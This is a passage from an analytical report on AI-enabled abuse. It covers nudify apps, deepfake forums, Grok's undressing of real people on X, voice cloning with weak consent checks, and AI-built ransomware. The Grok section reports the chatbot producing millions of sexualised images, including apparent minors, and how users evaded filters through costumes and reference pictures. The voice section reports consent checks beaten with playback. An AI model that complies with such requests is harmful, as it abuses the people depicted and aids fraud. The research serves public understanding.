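Following the same sites over time avoids the problem of changing definitions. Visits to Indicator's ten leading sites grew by only 4% in six months of 2025. One of the best-known more than doubled its traffic over roughly the same period, to 1.98 million visits in October, so the other nine together probably lost some. Users seem to have been moving between sites more than arriving in large numbers. A fixed group of ten excludes new competitors, so the whole market may have grown faster than 4%. Even so, the 4% figure is weak evidence for a surge in 2025. The websites' big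 expansion seems to have come around 2023, when Lakatos recorded a rise of more than 2,000% in spam links to these services on platforms including Reddit and X.

The revenue estimate gives a rough idea of how many visitors paid. If the 85 sites took in $3 million a month and each paying customer spent $10 a month, about 300,000 people paid, or fewer than 2% of visitors. The true share depends on how much customers spend, which nobody outside the companies knows. Because of the free images, more people must have made at least one picture than paid, perhaps several times as many.

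### Two forums

Skilled users remained after the apps came. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) compared where skilled and less skilled users gather. They collected 282,154 comments from a long-running thread for sexual deepfakes on 4chan, a forum where almost everyone posts anonymously, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities for AI-made pornography. Both sets cover 9 June to 21 November 2025.

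On 4chan, people mostly discussed tools for making pictures on their own computers. LoRA files came up in 13,834 comments and commercial nudify products in only 284. The guides that members linked led to 156 LoRA files of 141 famous women and none of men. Of the reactions to shared LoRA files, 90% were positive, while 30% of the reactions to links for commercial products were negative. These users look down on the apps, which they can adjust less than their own models.

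Reddit users rarely mentioned the methods that require skill. The model that 4chan users mentioned most often for undressing people came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit. Instead, 3,683 Reddit posts and comments named one of 54 commercial apps. Two thirds of the 1,543 people who named an app also posted a referral link, which typically earned them free credits if somebody signed up. App users depend on the service staying online, unlike 4chan users who keep a model on their own hard drive. When a Telegram bot stopped working in October, one user complained about losing unused credits and another recommended a different service.

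The contrast is real, but the study's design makes it look starker. Medeiros and colleagues chose a 4chan thread devoted to making such images, whereas much of the Reddit material concerned fictional characters. They systematically searched the Reddit posts only for commercial apps, because the program that sorted the 4chan comments by purpose did not work well on Reddit. They also did not test users' skills, so the evidence for lower skill on Reddit is the kind of tool people promoted there, and automated accounts may have posted a good part of that promotion.

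4chan also gives beginners a way to become skilled. Medeiros and colleagues found 17,702 requests for pictures, but only 62 that were fulfilled in a reply. Their sorting program tends to miss some cases, so the real number is higher, but most people evidently didn't get a picture. They could turn to an app or learn to make one themselves. Among the few users who posted under a name, 172 shared images. Of these, 71 had started out in other roles, and 40 of those 71 had previously exchanged messages with somebody who taught or shared tools. Medeiros and colleagues think these teachers help others start making images. That is plausible, but they don't report how many people who never made an image had also talked to a teacher, and determined beginners are more likely to ask for help in the first place.

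Requesters on the skilled forum mostly wanted images of celebrities. They asked for famous people in 6,098 comments and for people they knew in 190. One commenter claimed to have trained a file for every girl they knew. But for most people with a grudge against a colleague or an ex-girlfriend, an app that works from one photo is the more obvious tool.

### Who has been harmed

Since 2023, many of the known victims have been schoolgirls. Students at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have used nudify tools to make sexual images of classmates, according to reports that Medeiros and colleagues cite. These cases have at least 600 identified victims, more than 60 of them in a single North American case. Journalists and police never hear of most incidents, so the true numbers must be far higher. A few offenders with an app can harm many people, as in the North American case, so the number of victims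 is a poor guide to the number of offenders.

Surveys reach victims who never told anybody in authority:

- In Spain, one in five young people told Save the Children that somebody had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were still minors, as Lakatos reported in 2025.
- In the United States, 6% of 13- to 17-year-olds told Thorn, a child-protection organisation, that they had been targets, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*.
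- The same page gives an estimate by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, of up to 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries.
- In surveys cited by Hawkins and colleagues, 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" one.

These questions are too different for their results to be compared. Hundreds of students can have "heard of" a case involving a single victim at their school, and a British teenager may have experienced a deepfake by seeing one of somebody else. The Spanish figure is more than three times the American one, but it covers respondents' whole childhood, whereas some of the Americans were only 13. Even the lowest figure, Thorn's 6%, is more than one teenager in twenty.

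Each of these figures covers a single point in time, so none of them measures growth. That would require the same organisation to ask a similar group the same question every year. The figures don't measure the number of offenders either. ISD's reading of online posts provides some evidence about offenders' motives, which include control over women and public humiliation as well as sexual gratification, but none about how common offenders are.

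The evidence for growth in tools is therefore much better than the evidence for growth in people harmed. Still, harm has probably grown too. In 2019 the deepfakes on the leading pornography sites were almost all of entertainers, and by the middle of the 2020s surveys in several countries found victims among ordinary teenagers. Schools have presumably always had bullies, but now those bullies have a tool that needs one photo and no skill. The evidence does not show how fast the number of victims has risen since 2023, or whether it levelled off in 2025 as the traffic to the leading sites did.

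AI-made child sexual abuse imagery raises the same difficulty. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed, described offenders' methods and quoted their comments in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). Medeiros and colleagues note that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received over 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate abuse imagery from uploaded pictures or written prompts. The service may have refused some of these attempts. Like counts of banned accounts, the reports leave out people who run a model at home, and their number can rise because companies check more.

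## Image editing inside a social network: the Grok case

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, divides the use of a nudify website into four steps: finding a tool, obtaining and uploading a photo of the victim, generating the fake in private, and posting it somewhere else. From late December 2025, a single reply on the social network X did all four. Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns X, makes the chatbot Grok, which has a public account that X users can address. A user only had to write something like "put her in a bikini" under a woman's photo. Grok took the photo from the thread and posted the altered version underneath, where anyone reading the thread could see it.

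The people who saw the images often included the woman pictured. Lawfare, a site on law and security, describes how each reply could send her a notification, and how each notification was a new instance of harassment. ISD concluded from the public requests that some people wanted the victim to know about the abuse and wanted others to see it. Nudify sites were less useful to these people because they deliver pictures privately. Grok probably didn't enable many more people to make fakes, since the websites already required no skill. But it reduced the effort to writing one sentence, and the audience may have given a motive to people who had none before.

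### From launch to restriction

xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content to Grok in August 2025, according to TechSpot. The feature for altering real photos reached X's users on 29 December, in the account carried by the news aggregator Newswav. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before these posts. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, there were more than 4.4 million, 14 times as many.

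Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January, a post from the Grok account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. X warned that anyone prompting Grok for illegal content would be treated like someone who uploaded it. But the function stayed open to everybody until 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), when X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still undress people in images. Journalists cited by Ding and colleagues reported that everyone else could still reach the same image model through Grok's website, its phone app and other parts of X.

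On 14 January, X announced safeguards to stop all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

### Counting the images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. Using AI-assisted analysis, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The estimate for the whole period is 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot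 Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error on a share p among n images is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 31,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 cases, so its margin is much larger relative to the estimate, giving a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

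These margins cover only sampling error, and the definition of "sexualised" matters more. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed somebody in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify. The three million therefore include an unknown number of jokes, self-portraits and pictures made with the subject's consent.

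CCDH also has an adversarial relationship with X. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on the platform, and his appeal against the dismissal of that lawsuit was still pending in January 2026. But two other analyses support the scale of CCDH's estimate. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to search for sexualised images of women and checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the French nonprofit AI Forensics, looked for images of people in minimal attire.

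| Analysis | Images examined | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | From 29 December, 11 days | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

Women made up 81% of the scantily dressed people Bouchaud counted, or about 43% of all the images. This is close to Conger and colleagues' 41%, which amounts to 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Two to three million seems a safe estimate for sexualised images of all people, as long as "sexualised" is defined broadly.

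CCDH's figure for children is a central estimate of the number of sexualised images of people who looked like children, some of which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) turns this estimate into a minimum, "at least" 23,000, and describes all the images as child sexual abuse. One child can appear in many images, so nobody knows how many children were affected.

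For comparison, the forum MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At the rate CCDH estimated, Grok made more pictures than that in about four hours, though many were far milder than a pornographic video. Researchers could count Grok's pictures only because it published them. They can't tell whether Grok also outproduced the nudify apps, which make their pictures in private.

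### Why the surge happened

The timing suggests that publicity drove the increase. Users had the new feature on 29 and 30 December, but the number of images rose sharply after Musk's posts on the 31st. His posts don't account for all of the 14-fold rise, since the two-day-old feature would have kept spreading without them and newspapers soon covered the story. The count also covers every image from the account, including harmless ones.

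Publicity was so effective because the tool was so easy to use. People who read about DeepNude in 2019 still had to download a program, but someone who saw a Grok picture could copy the request above it and have their own within moments. The next reader could then see what to type from that exchange. The effects of packaging and publicity are hard to separate here because the same public reply delivered the picture and advertised the tool.

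The misuse depended on weak safeguards. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, while an estimated 83.5 million people used the chatbot each month at the end of that year. If a filter had blocked nearly all the requests, most people who tried the feature because of Musk's posts would have been refused. Other companies' filters also let some requests through. Ding and colleagues note that WIRED found people using ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. But those chatbots show the picture only to the person who asked for it, so a user who wants to humiliate somebody still has to post it.

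The paywall of 9 January is the best evidence on the effect of free access. It was introduced near the height of the scandal and didn't change Grok's public replies, and the weak safeguards stayed in place for another five days. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. Many users evidently weren't willing to pay for a subscription, like the booter customers who gave up when they could no longer use PayPal. Some may have moved to Grok's free website, where nobody outside the company could count their images, so the drop in public images may overstate the drop in images made.

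These causes multiply each other, so the surge can't be divided into separate shares for packaging and publicity. Publicity probably determined when the surge came. Its size depended on a free tool that needed only a one-sentence request, refused little and supplied an audience. To isolate the effect of the public reply, researchers could compare the public replies with the private images that people made on Grok's own website, using the same model under similarly weak safeguards. They would need the numbers from xAI.

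### What happened after January

ISD searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance and found over 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most were posted in the roughly two weeks up to 11 January, an average of at least 15,000 a day. There were about 33,000 in February and about 15,000 in March, or about 500 a day in March. By this measure, daily requests fell about 97% from their peak.

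ISD's search must have missed many requests, since CCDH's figure of three million sexualised images in 11 days is several times the number it found in five months. X may have deleted many posts before the search, and users can phrase a request in many ways. If they switched to less obvious wording after the restrictions, the real fall was smaller than 97%. It was surely still large, but curiosity and news coverage were fading in the same weeks, so the restrictions can't explain all of it.

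ISD also remarked that Grok "appears to have stopped producing the requested content", but Fontana and colleagues found otherwise. X had refused them official access to its data, so they used ten of their own accounts to open Grok's replies page at random times and record the latest exchanges, about twenty at a time. They collected 2,039,067 conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

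An AI model, Qwen3.5, then flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which the user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator checked each of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

The gap between 2.94% and 3.05% reflects only the treatment of those 57 cases, and the real uncertainty is larger. Three annotators each judged a test set of 200 conversations and sometimes disagreed about what counts as intimate. The model found about 98% of the true cases in that set, which corresponds to roughly one missed case among the 100 conversations it had not flagged. But it had flagged half of the test set, compared with 5% of the full data. If it missed unflagged cases at the same rate in the full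 data, it missed nearly 500, and the true share was about 4%. A single missed case is too few to establish this, but it is a reason to treat 3% as a low estimate.

ISD searched for undressing requests and formed an impression of how Grok responded, while Fontana and colleagues started from conversations that contained a generated image. Their sample therefore leaves out most refusals, so they can't calculate what share of requests succeeded. Grok may well have refused most of the blunt requests that ISD read and still produced the images in the Delft sample. It had not stopped producing such images, though, since that sample alone contains about 40 confirmed cases a day.

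The successful requests suggest how users got around the new safeguards. Only 5.2% asked for a bikini or other swimwear, the kind of picture that had made Grok notorious and that X had specifically promised to block. More often, users asked for more revealing clothing (60.4%) or a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit (54.1%). These categories overlap because one conversation could contain several requests. In 28.4%, users asked for a particular costume, typically by supplying a second picture to copy it from. A filter that checks only the words of each request will miss many of these. Some requests were direct, however, and 42.2% involved removing clothes or otherwise exposing more skin.

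A few people made many of the images. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone who had requested a picture. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the total, and the nine most active for 20%. X had put the function behind a paywall by then, so most casual users may have left while more determined ones remained. The study has no similar sample from early January with which to test this.

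Most of the conversations (85.9%) had a single target, and 80.9% of all targets appeared to be women. The other 19.1% appeared to be men, a much larger share than in the collections of add-on files for real people, perhaps because some users were mocking politicians. One user asked for Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume, and Musk was among the most frequent targets.

| Public role of the target | Share of targets |
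|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |

The AI model guessed these roles, and it was right only 52% of the time in a sample the researchers checked. Fontana and colleagues consider the share of private individuals a conservative estimate, but the model could also have mistaken little-known content creators for private people. The table still shows that fame was not a requirement.

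The sexualised share of Grok's images was 65% in CCDH's count and 3% in Fontana and colleagues', but the difference does not measure the effect of the restrictions because the two studies used different definitions. CCDH counted anyone in swimwear, whether or not a user had asked for it, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person. Fontana and colleagues also have no data from before the restrictions and make no claim about a trend. The evidence as a whole suggests that the paywall and the safeguards ended the mass abuse on X but left a small, steady amount. They did much less about images that people made privately with the same model.

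### Proceedings against X and xAI

Governments reacted within days, but almost a year later the two main European investigations had not reached a decision. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a case on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called the new safeguards "a welcome development" and continued its investigation. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026), updated on 14 October, the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It set aside X's duties specific to children after X fixed a fault, not directly related to the Grok reports, that had let some unverified accounts see pornography.

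At that point Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which it must do before it can find against X. It planned another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site. The UK Information Commissioner's Office has also opened an investigation, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

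British law treats Grok on X differently from the standalone Grok service. Building Grok into a social network made it more harmful, but doing so also allowed Ofcom to examine the pictures Grok posts there. Early in the case, Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that form of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

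The European Commission faces a similar question about the boundary between X and Grok. In early 2026 it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, the same week a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect.

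By March 2026, French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If they are right, the publicity that set off the surge was partly deliberate. In the United States, private plaintiffs allege in an amended complaint that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". The company also faces accusations that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

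## Voice cloning: from speech research to consumer services

The picture could humiliate the woman even though anyone reading the thread could see that Grok had made it. A voice clone, meaning synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, usually does harm only if the listener believes it. The best-known example is a phone call in which a crying "grandson" asks for bail money. There is good evidence that cloning a voice became cheap and easy between 2016 and 2023, but much weaker evidence that this increased fraud.

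### How a clone is made

In 2018, Google researchers combined three neural networks in a design that many later tools copied. The first network, a speaker encoder, reduces a recording to an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice but not the words spoken. The second uses this list and a written sentence to predict a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency should be at each moment. The third turns the spectrogram into sound.

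Developers train the encoder on many speakers until two recordings of one person give similar lists and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, e₁ and e₂, is the cosine:

c = (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| |e₂|)

If the lists had only two numbers each, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0. Real lists are longer. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) compared six public speaker encoders, whose lists contain between 192 and 512 numbers.

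Copying a new voice with this design takes no further training. The speech generator has learned from many other people how the numbers relate to the sound of a voice, so the new recording only has to pass through the encoder. Some newer systems, such as Alibaba's CosyVoice 2, also take the recording itself as a prompt and continue speaking in the same voice, much as a language model continues a text.

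Tang and Groh used a commercial service, Cartesia Sonic 3, to blend pairs of cloned voices, then asked listeners to compare each blend with a real recording of one of the two speakers. Listeners answered "same speaker" 24% of the time when that person's voice made up at most a tenth of the blend, 37% when the blend was roughly even, and 55% when the clone was unmixed.

### From a day of speech to a few seconds

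DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its 2016 speech generator WaveNet on almost 25 hours of English read by a professional speaker. Google's 2018 design could imitate a stranger after about five seconds of speech, but anyone working from the published paper had to program and train three neural networks. A year later Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège, put his own version on GitHub with the networks already trained. Users still had to install programming tools, and the cloned voices sounded rough.

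ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning website in January 2023. Within days, 4chan users had cloned celebrities' voices to read out abuse, and the company restricted cloning to paying customers, as X later did with Grok's image generation. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that by July 2026, the reading app Speechify asked for 5 to 60 seconds of audio to clone a voice, which users could upload or record in the browser.

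| Stage | Speech needed | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| WaveNet, 2016 | Almost 25 hours | Write the program and train it on the voice |
| Google's design, 2018 | About 5 seconds | Write the program and train it once for all voices |
| Jemine's code, 2019 | About 5 seconds | Install and run it |
| Speechify, 2026 | 5 to 60 seconds | Upload or record a clip, tick a box, pay |

By 2018, five years before the ElevenLabs website launched, the amount of audio needed to clone a voice had already fallen to seconds. Later services removed the remaining work but also produced much better speech, so either change could explain any increase in misuse after 2023.

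Some developers withheld their voice-cloning systems or limited access to them. In 2016 Adobe demonstrated VoCo, which needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech, but never sold it. Microsoft described VALL-E, which needed three seconds, in January 2023 without releasing the model. Meta announced Voicebox that June but also withheld the model, citing the risk of misuse. OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024 but let only a small group of partners use it. These decisions hardly delayed the public's access to the technique. Before the end of 2023 Coqui, a small startup that has since closed, had released XTTS, a downloadable model that clones a voice from a few seconds of speech and still works.

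Withdrawing a model after release works even less well. Microsoft published the speech model VibeVoice in August 2025 and disabled its code repository within weeks, because people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Others had already made copies, which they kept online.

As of late 2026, open-weight models that imitate a voice from a short sample include XTTS, F5-TTS, Alibaba's CosyVoice 2 and Qwen3-TTS, and Resemble AI's Chatterbox. Like open-weight image models, they are harder to use than a website, but no provider can refuse a request.

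### Asking for consent

A company that offers voice cloning through a website can at least ask whether the speaker has agreed. In March 2025 the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six services, in which it tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings. According to IT Brew, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required the researchers to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to use the voice. Four of the six services offered cloning for free. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, Thomas Claburn reported in The Register.

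A tick box may make a thoughtless user stop and think, as the British adverts about booters seem to have done, but it doesn't verify anything, so a fraudster will tick it.

Descript required more, making the researchers record a statement of consent in the voice they wanted to clone. This stops someone who has only an old voicemail, unless they use another cloning tool to produce the statement. An automatic voice comparison is poorly suited to detecting a cloned statement, because a clone imitates the features that the comparison measures. Tang and Groh expect a bank's voice authentication to have the same weakness and to accept clones of a customer, including some that people would hear as somebody else.

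Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time for the first clone. The researchers got past this by playing a recording of the employee, but the resulting clone was not "compelling". The check therefore made cloning harder and the result worse, which makes it the most useful check in the test, though the evidence is one attempt with one voice. A stricter version would show the user a new sentence each time and check that both the words and the voice match. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* recommends a technical check of the speaker's consent but doesn't settle on one design.

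Speechify seems to have since added a script for users to read aloud, without checking that they read it. The Consumer Federation of America tested the service for a complaint that law students at the University of California, Los Angeles prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The complaint alleges that Speechify shows users a sentence to read but accepts a recording of any other words, and that users who upload a file skip the sentence. Users then see the same kind of tick box as in 2025. The testers then had cloned and ready-made voices read out known scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild needs $5,000 for bail.

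These are an advocacy group's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The prices described in the complaint may deter more casual users than the consent checks do. Speechify's free plan does not include cloning, and the cheapest plan that does costs $19 a month. The Federation alleges that Speechify bills for a full year upfront and gives no refunds, so someone who wants a single prank message would pay $228. It also alleges that users can get around the paywall.

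Two months after the test, Resemble AI released Chatterbox, software that anybody can run without a consent check. It adds an inaudible watermark to its output, but a user who controls the code can remove that step. The Federation tested only Speechify, so its complaint gives no information about what ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT or Descript have changed.

### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The political consultant Steven Kramer commissioned the call. Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made the audio for $150 using ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025).

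Kramer was fined $6 million, 40,000 times the price of the audio. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, was fined $1 million. Prosecutors also charged Kramer with two dozen crimes, including voter suppression, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, responded to the calls by outlawing AI-generated voices in scam robocalls.

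Packaging clearly lowered the skill threshold here, since Carpenter needed no training in speech technology. But a good impressionist could also have imitated Biden for 40 seconds. Kramer still needed voters' phone numbers and a company to carry the calls, which a political consultant can find far more easily than most people can. A cheap voice clone doesn't provide those things, but it is still just as easy to make. In 2026 the Consumer Federation used Speechify to clone Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the robocall's message.

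### Can listeners tell?

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people and played the clones to 604 listeners in two experiments. In the first, listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some of the voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs that combined a person's real voice with their clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

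In the second experiment, the listeners knew that some voices were artificial and had to pick them out. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Many other studies report accuracies between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) found that training people in what to listen for brings only modest gains.

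Compared with real recordings, the clones in Tang and Groh's study did about as well as those in Barrington and colleagues' study. In both, for every 100 times that listeners accepted a second real recording of a speaker, they accepted a clone about 85 times. Tang and Groh's 1,290 listeners rejected clones more often, judging a clone and a real recording to be from different people 41% of the time, but they also said this of two real recordings of one speaker 31% of the time. Those recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, in which a person can sound quite different, while Barrington and colleagues' speakers had all recorded themselves answering a series of prompts.

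The smallest study found the lowest accuracy. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to the openings of scam calls, half read by humans and half by AI, and only 37.5% of their answers were right, which is worse than random guessing. The 16 clips used just two human speakers and two artificial voices, so one stilted human speaker could account for much of this result. The artificial voices were stock voices that did not imitate anyone, so the study is more relevant to calls from someone pretending to be a bank employee than from someone pretending to be a grandson.

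These experiments differ greatly from a phone call from a relative in trouble. The victim of such a call hasn't been told to listen for a fake, may be frightened, and hears the voice over a telephone line, all of which should help the fraudster. But the victim has known the real voice for years, and people match familiar voices much better than unfamiliar ones. In about four-fifths of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener did not identify the real speaker by name. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also tested unfamiliar voices. These studies show that a cheap clone can fool many strangers, but they don't measure how often it would fool a close relative of the speaker.

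### Did fraud increase?

The Biden robocall is a confirmed clone because Carpenter told NBC News in February 2024 that he had made the audio. Most reports of cloned voices are only suspicions. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a call from someone claiming to be his son, who said in tears that he had been in a car accident with a pregnant woman and was in jail. His real son called before Schildhorn sent any money, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*. Schildhorn may well have heard a clone, but fraudsters made this kind of call long before cloning existed, relying on sobs and a parent's panic. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether the voice was a clone or a human impersonator.

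Surveys of victims have the same problem. McAfee, which sells security software, surveyed 7,000 people in 2023, and 25% said they had experienced an AI voice scam (about 10%) or knew somebody who had (15%). The 10% is the better measure of how common these scams are, but it still counts everyone who believed a voice was artificial, whether or not they could check.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the newest American complaint figures. Of about a million complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI. Those complaints involved losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses.

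| Complaints that mention AI, 2025 | Number | Losses | Share of all losses to this crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails and payment requests | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7 million | 0.9% |

The AI label means only that the complaint refers to AI. It covers cloned voices, fake videos of celebrities and chatbots that write love letters, and would presumably also cover a worthless "AI trading" scheme. It leaves out victims who never realised that they were listening to a machine. The FBI's closest figure for scams that clone a relative's voice is the more than $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, a part of romance and confidence fraud. This figure also depends on what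 victims believed they had heard.

The FTC's figures on impersonation are much larger but even less informative about AI. The FTC received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, up from about 845,000 in 2024 (FTC, 2026). Reported losses rose by nearly 20%, to $3.5 billion. Consumer groups cite this total in writing about voice cloning, as the Consumer Federation did in its complaint, but most of it may have nothing to do with cloned voices. Reports of government imposters rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls. According to the FTC, some of the most costly scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. As of March 2025, the agency had no specific data on voice cloning.

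Imposter scams' share of all reported fraud losses fell slightly, from about 24% in 2024 ($2.95 billion of $12.5 billion) to about 22% in 2025 ($3.5 billion of $16 billion). It should have risen if cloned voices were driving fraud. Complaints to Fraud.org, a website run by the National Consumers League, show a similar pattern. *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) has a category for people who pretend to be a friend or relative, which would include scams that use a cloned relative's voice. That category made up 1.6% of complaints and was down about 1% on the year, while phishing was up 86%. Online platforms also overtook phone calls as fraudsters' main way of reaching people, according to *Top Ten Scams of 2025*. These comparisons are crude, because growth in other kinds of fraud can hide real growth in voice scams, and Fraud.org's figures cover only people who choose to complain.

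One figure fits the opposite view better. The number of fraud reports to the FTC stayed level in 2024, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More convincing scams could explain this, but so could a shift towards types of fraud that succeed more often, or a growing tendency to report fraud only after losing money.

No public dataset isolates the effect of packaging on voice fraud. The FBI began recording mentions of AI in 2025, two years after ElevenLabs opened its website, so there is no earlier count for comparison. Still, scams that clone a relative's voice can explain only a small part of the recent rise in fraud. Total losses reported to the FBI grew by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if every distress scam had used a cloned voice and none had happened the year before, these scams would account for about 0.1% of that growth. Cloned voices in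 investment videos and fake calls from company bosses could account for much more, but the FBI doesn't count them separately.

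## Coding assistants and hacking by people with little skill

Hackers mostly need to get programs to run on somebody else's computer, and AI models are very good at writing and running programs. People with little skill can get this help from three kinds of product.

The oldest of these tools are ready-made criminal products. Besides booters, they include ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. The buyer doesn't have to understand the program but can only do what its author planned. Hackers call people who depend on such programs "script kiddies". A chat assistant such as ChatGPT can write a new program on request, but the user still has to run it, interpret the error messages and decide what to try next. An AI agent also does most of those steps for the user.

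Ready-made ransomware kits make it harder to estimate how much AI helps a would-be extortionist, whose best alternative to AI may be a kit from a criminal forum rather than a search engine. If a chatbot only helps a beginner write something like the kit, the beginner saves little more than the purchase price. An agent could add more by helping the beginner break into a company's network, which ransomware alone doesn't do.

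### Ransomware from $400

An early case of somebody with basic skills selling AI-built malware comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which a seller in Britain had used to develop ransomware. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and offered three products:

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| Ransomware program | $400 |
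| Ransomware kit with a control panel | $800 |
| Tool for hiding other programs from security software | $1,200 |

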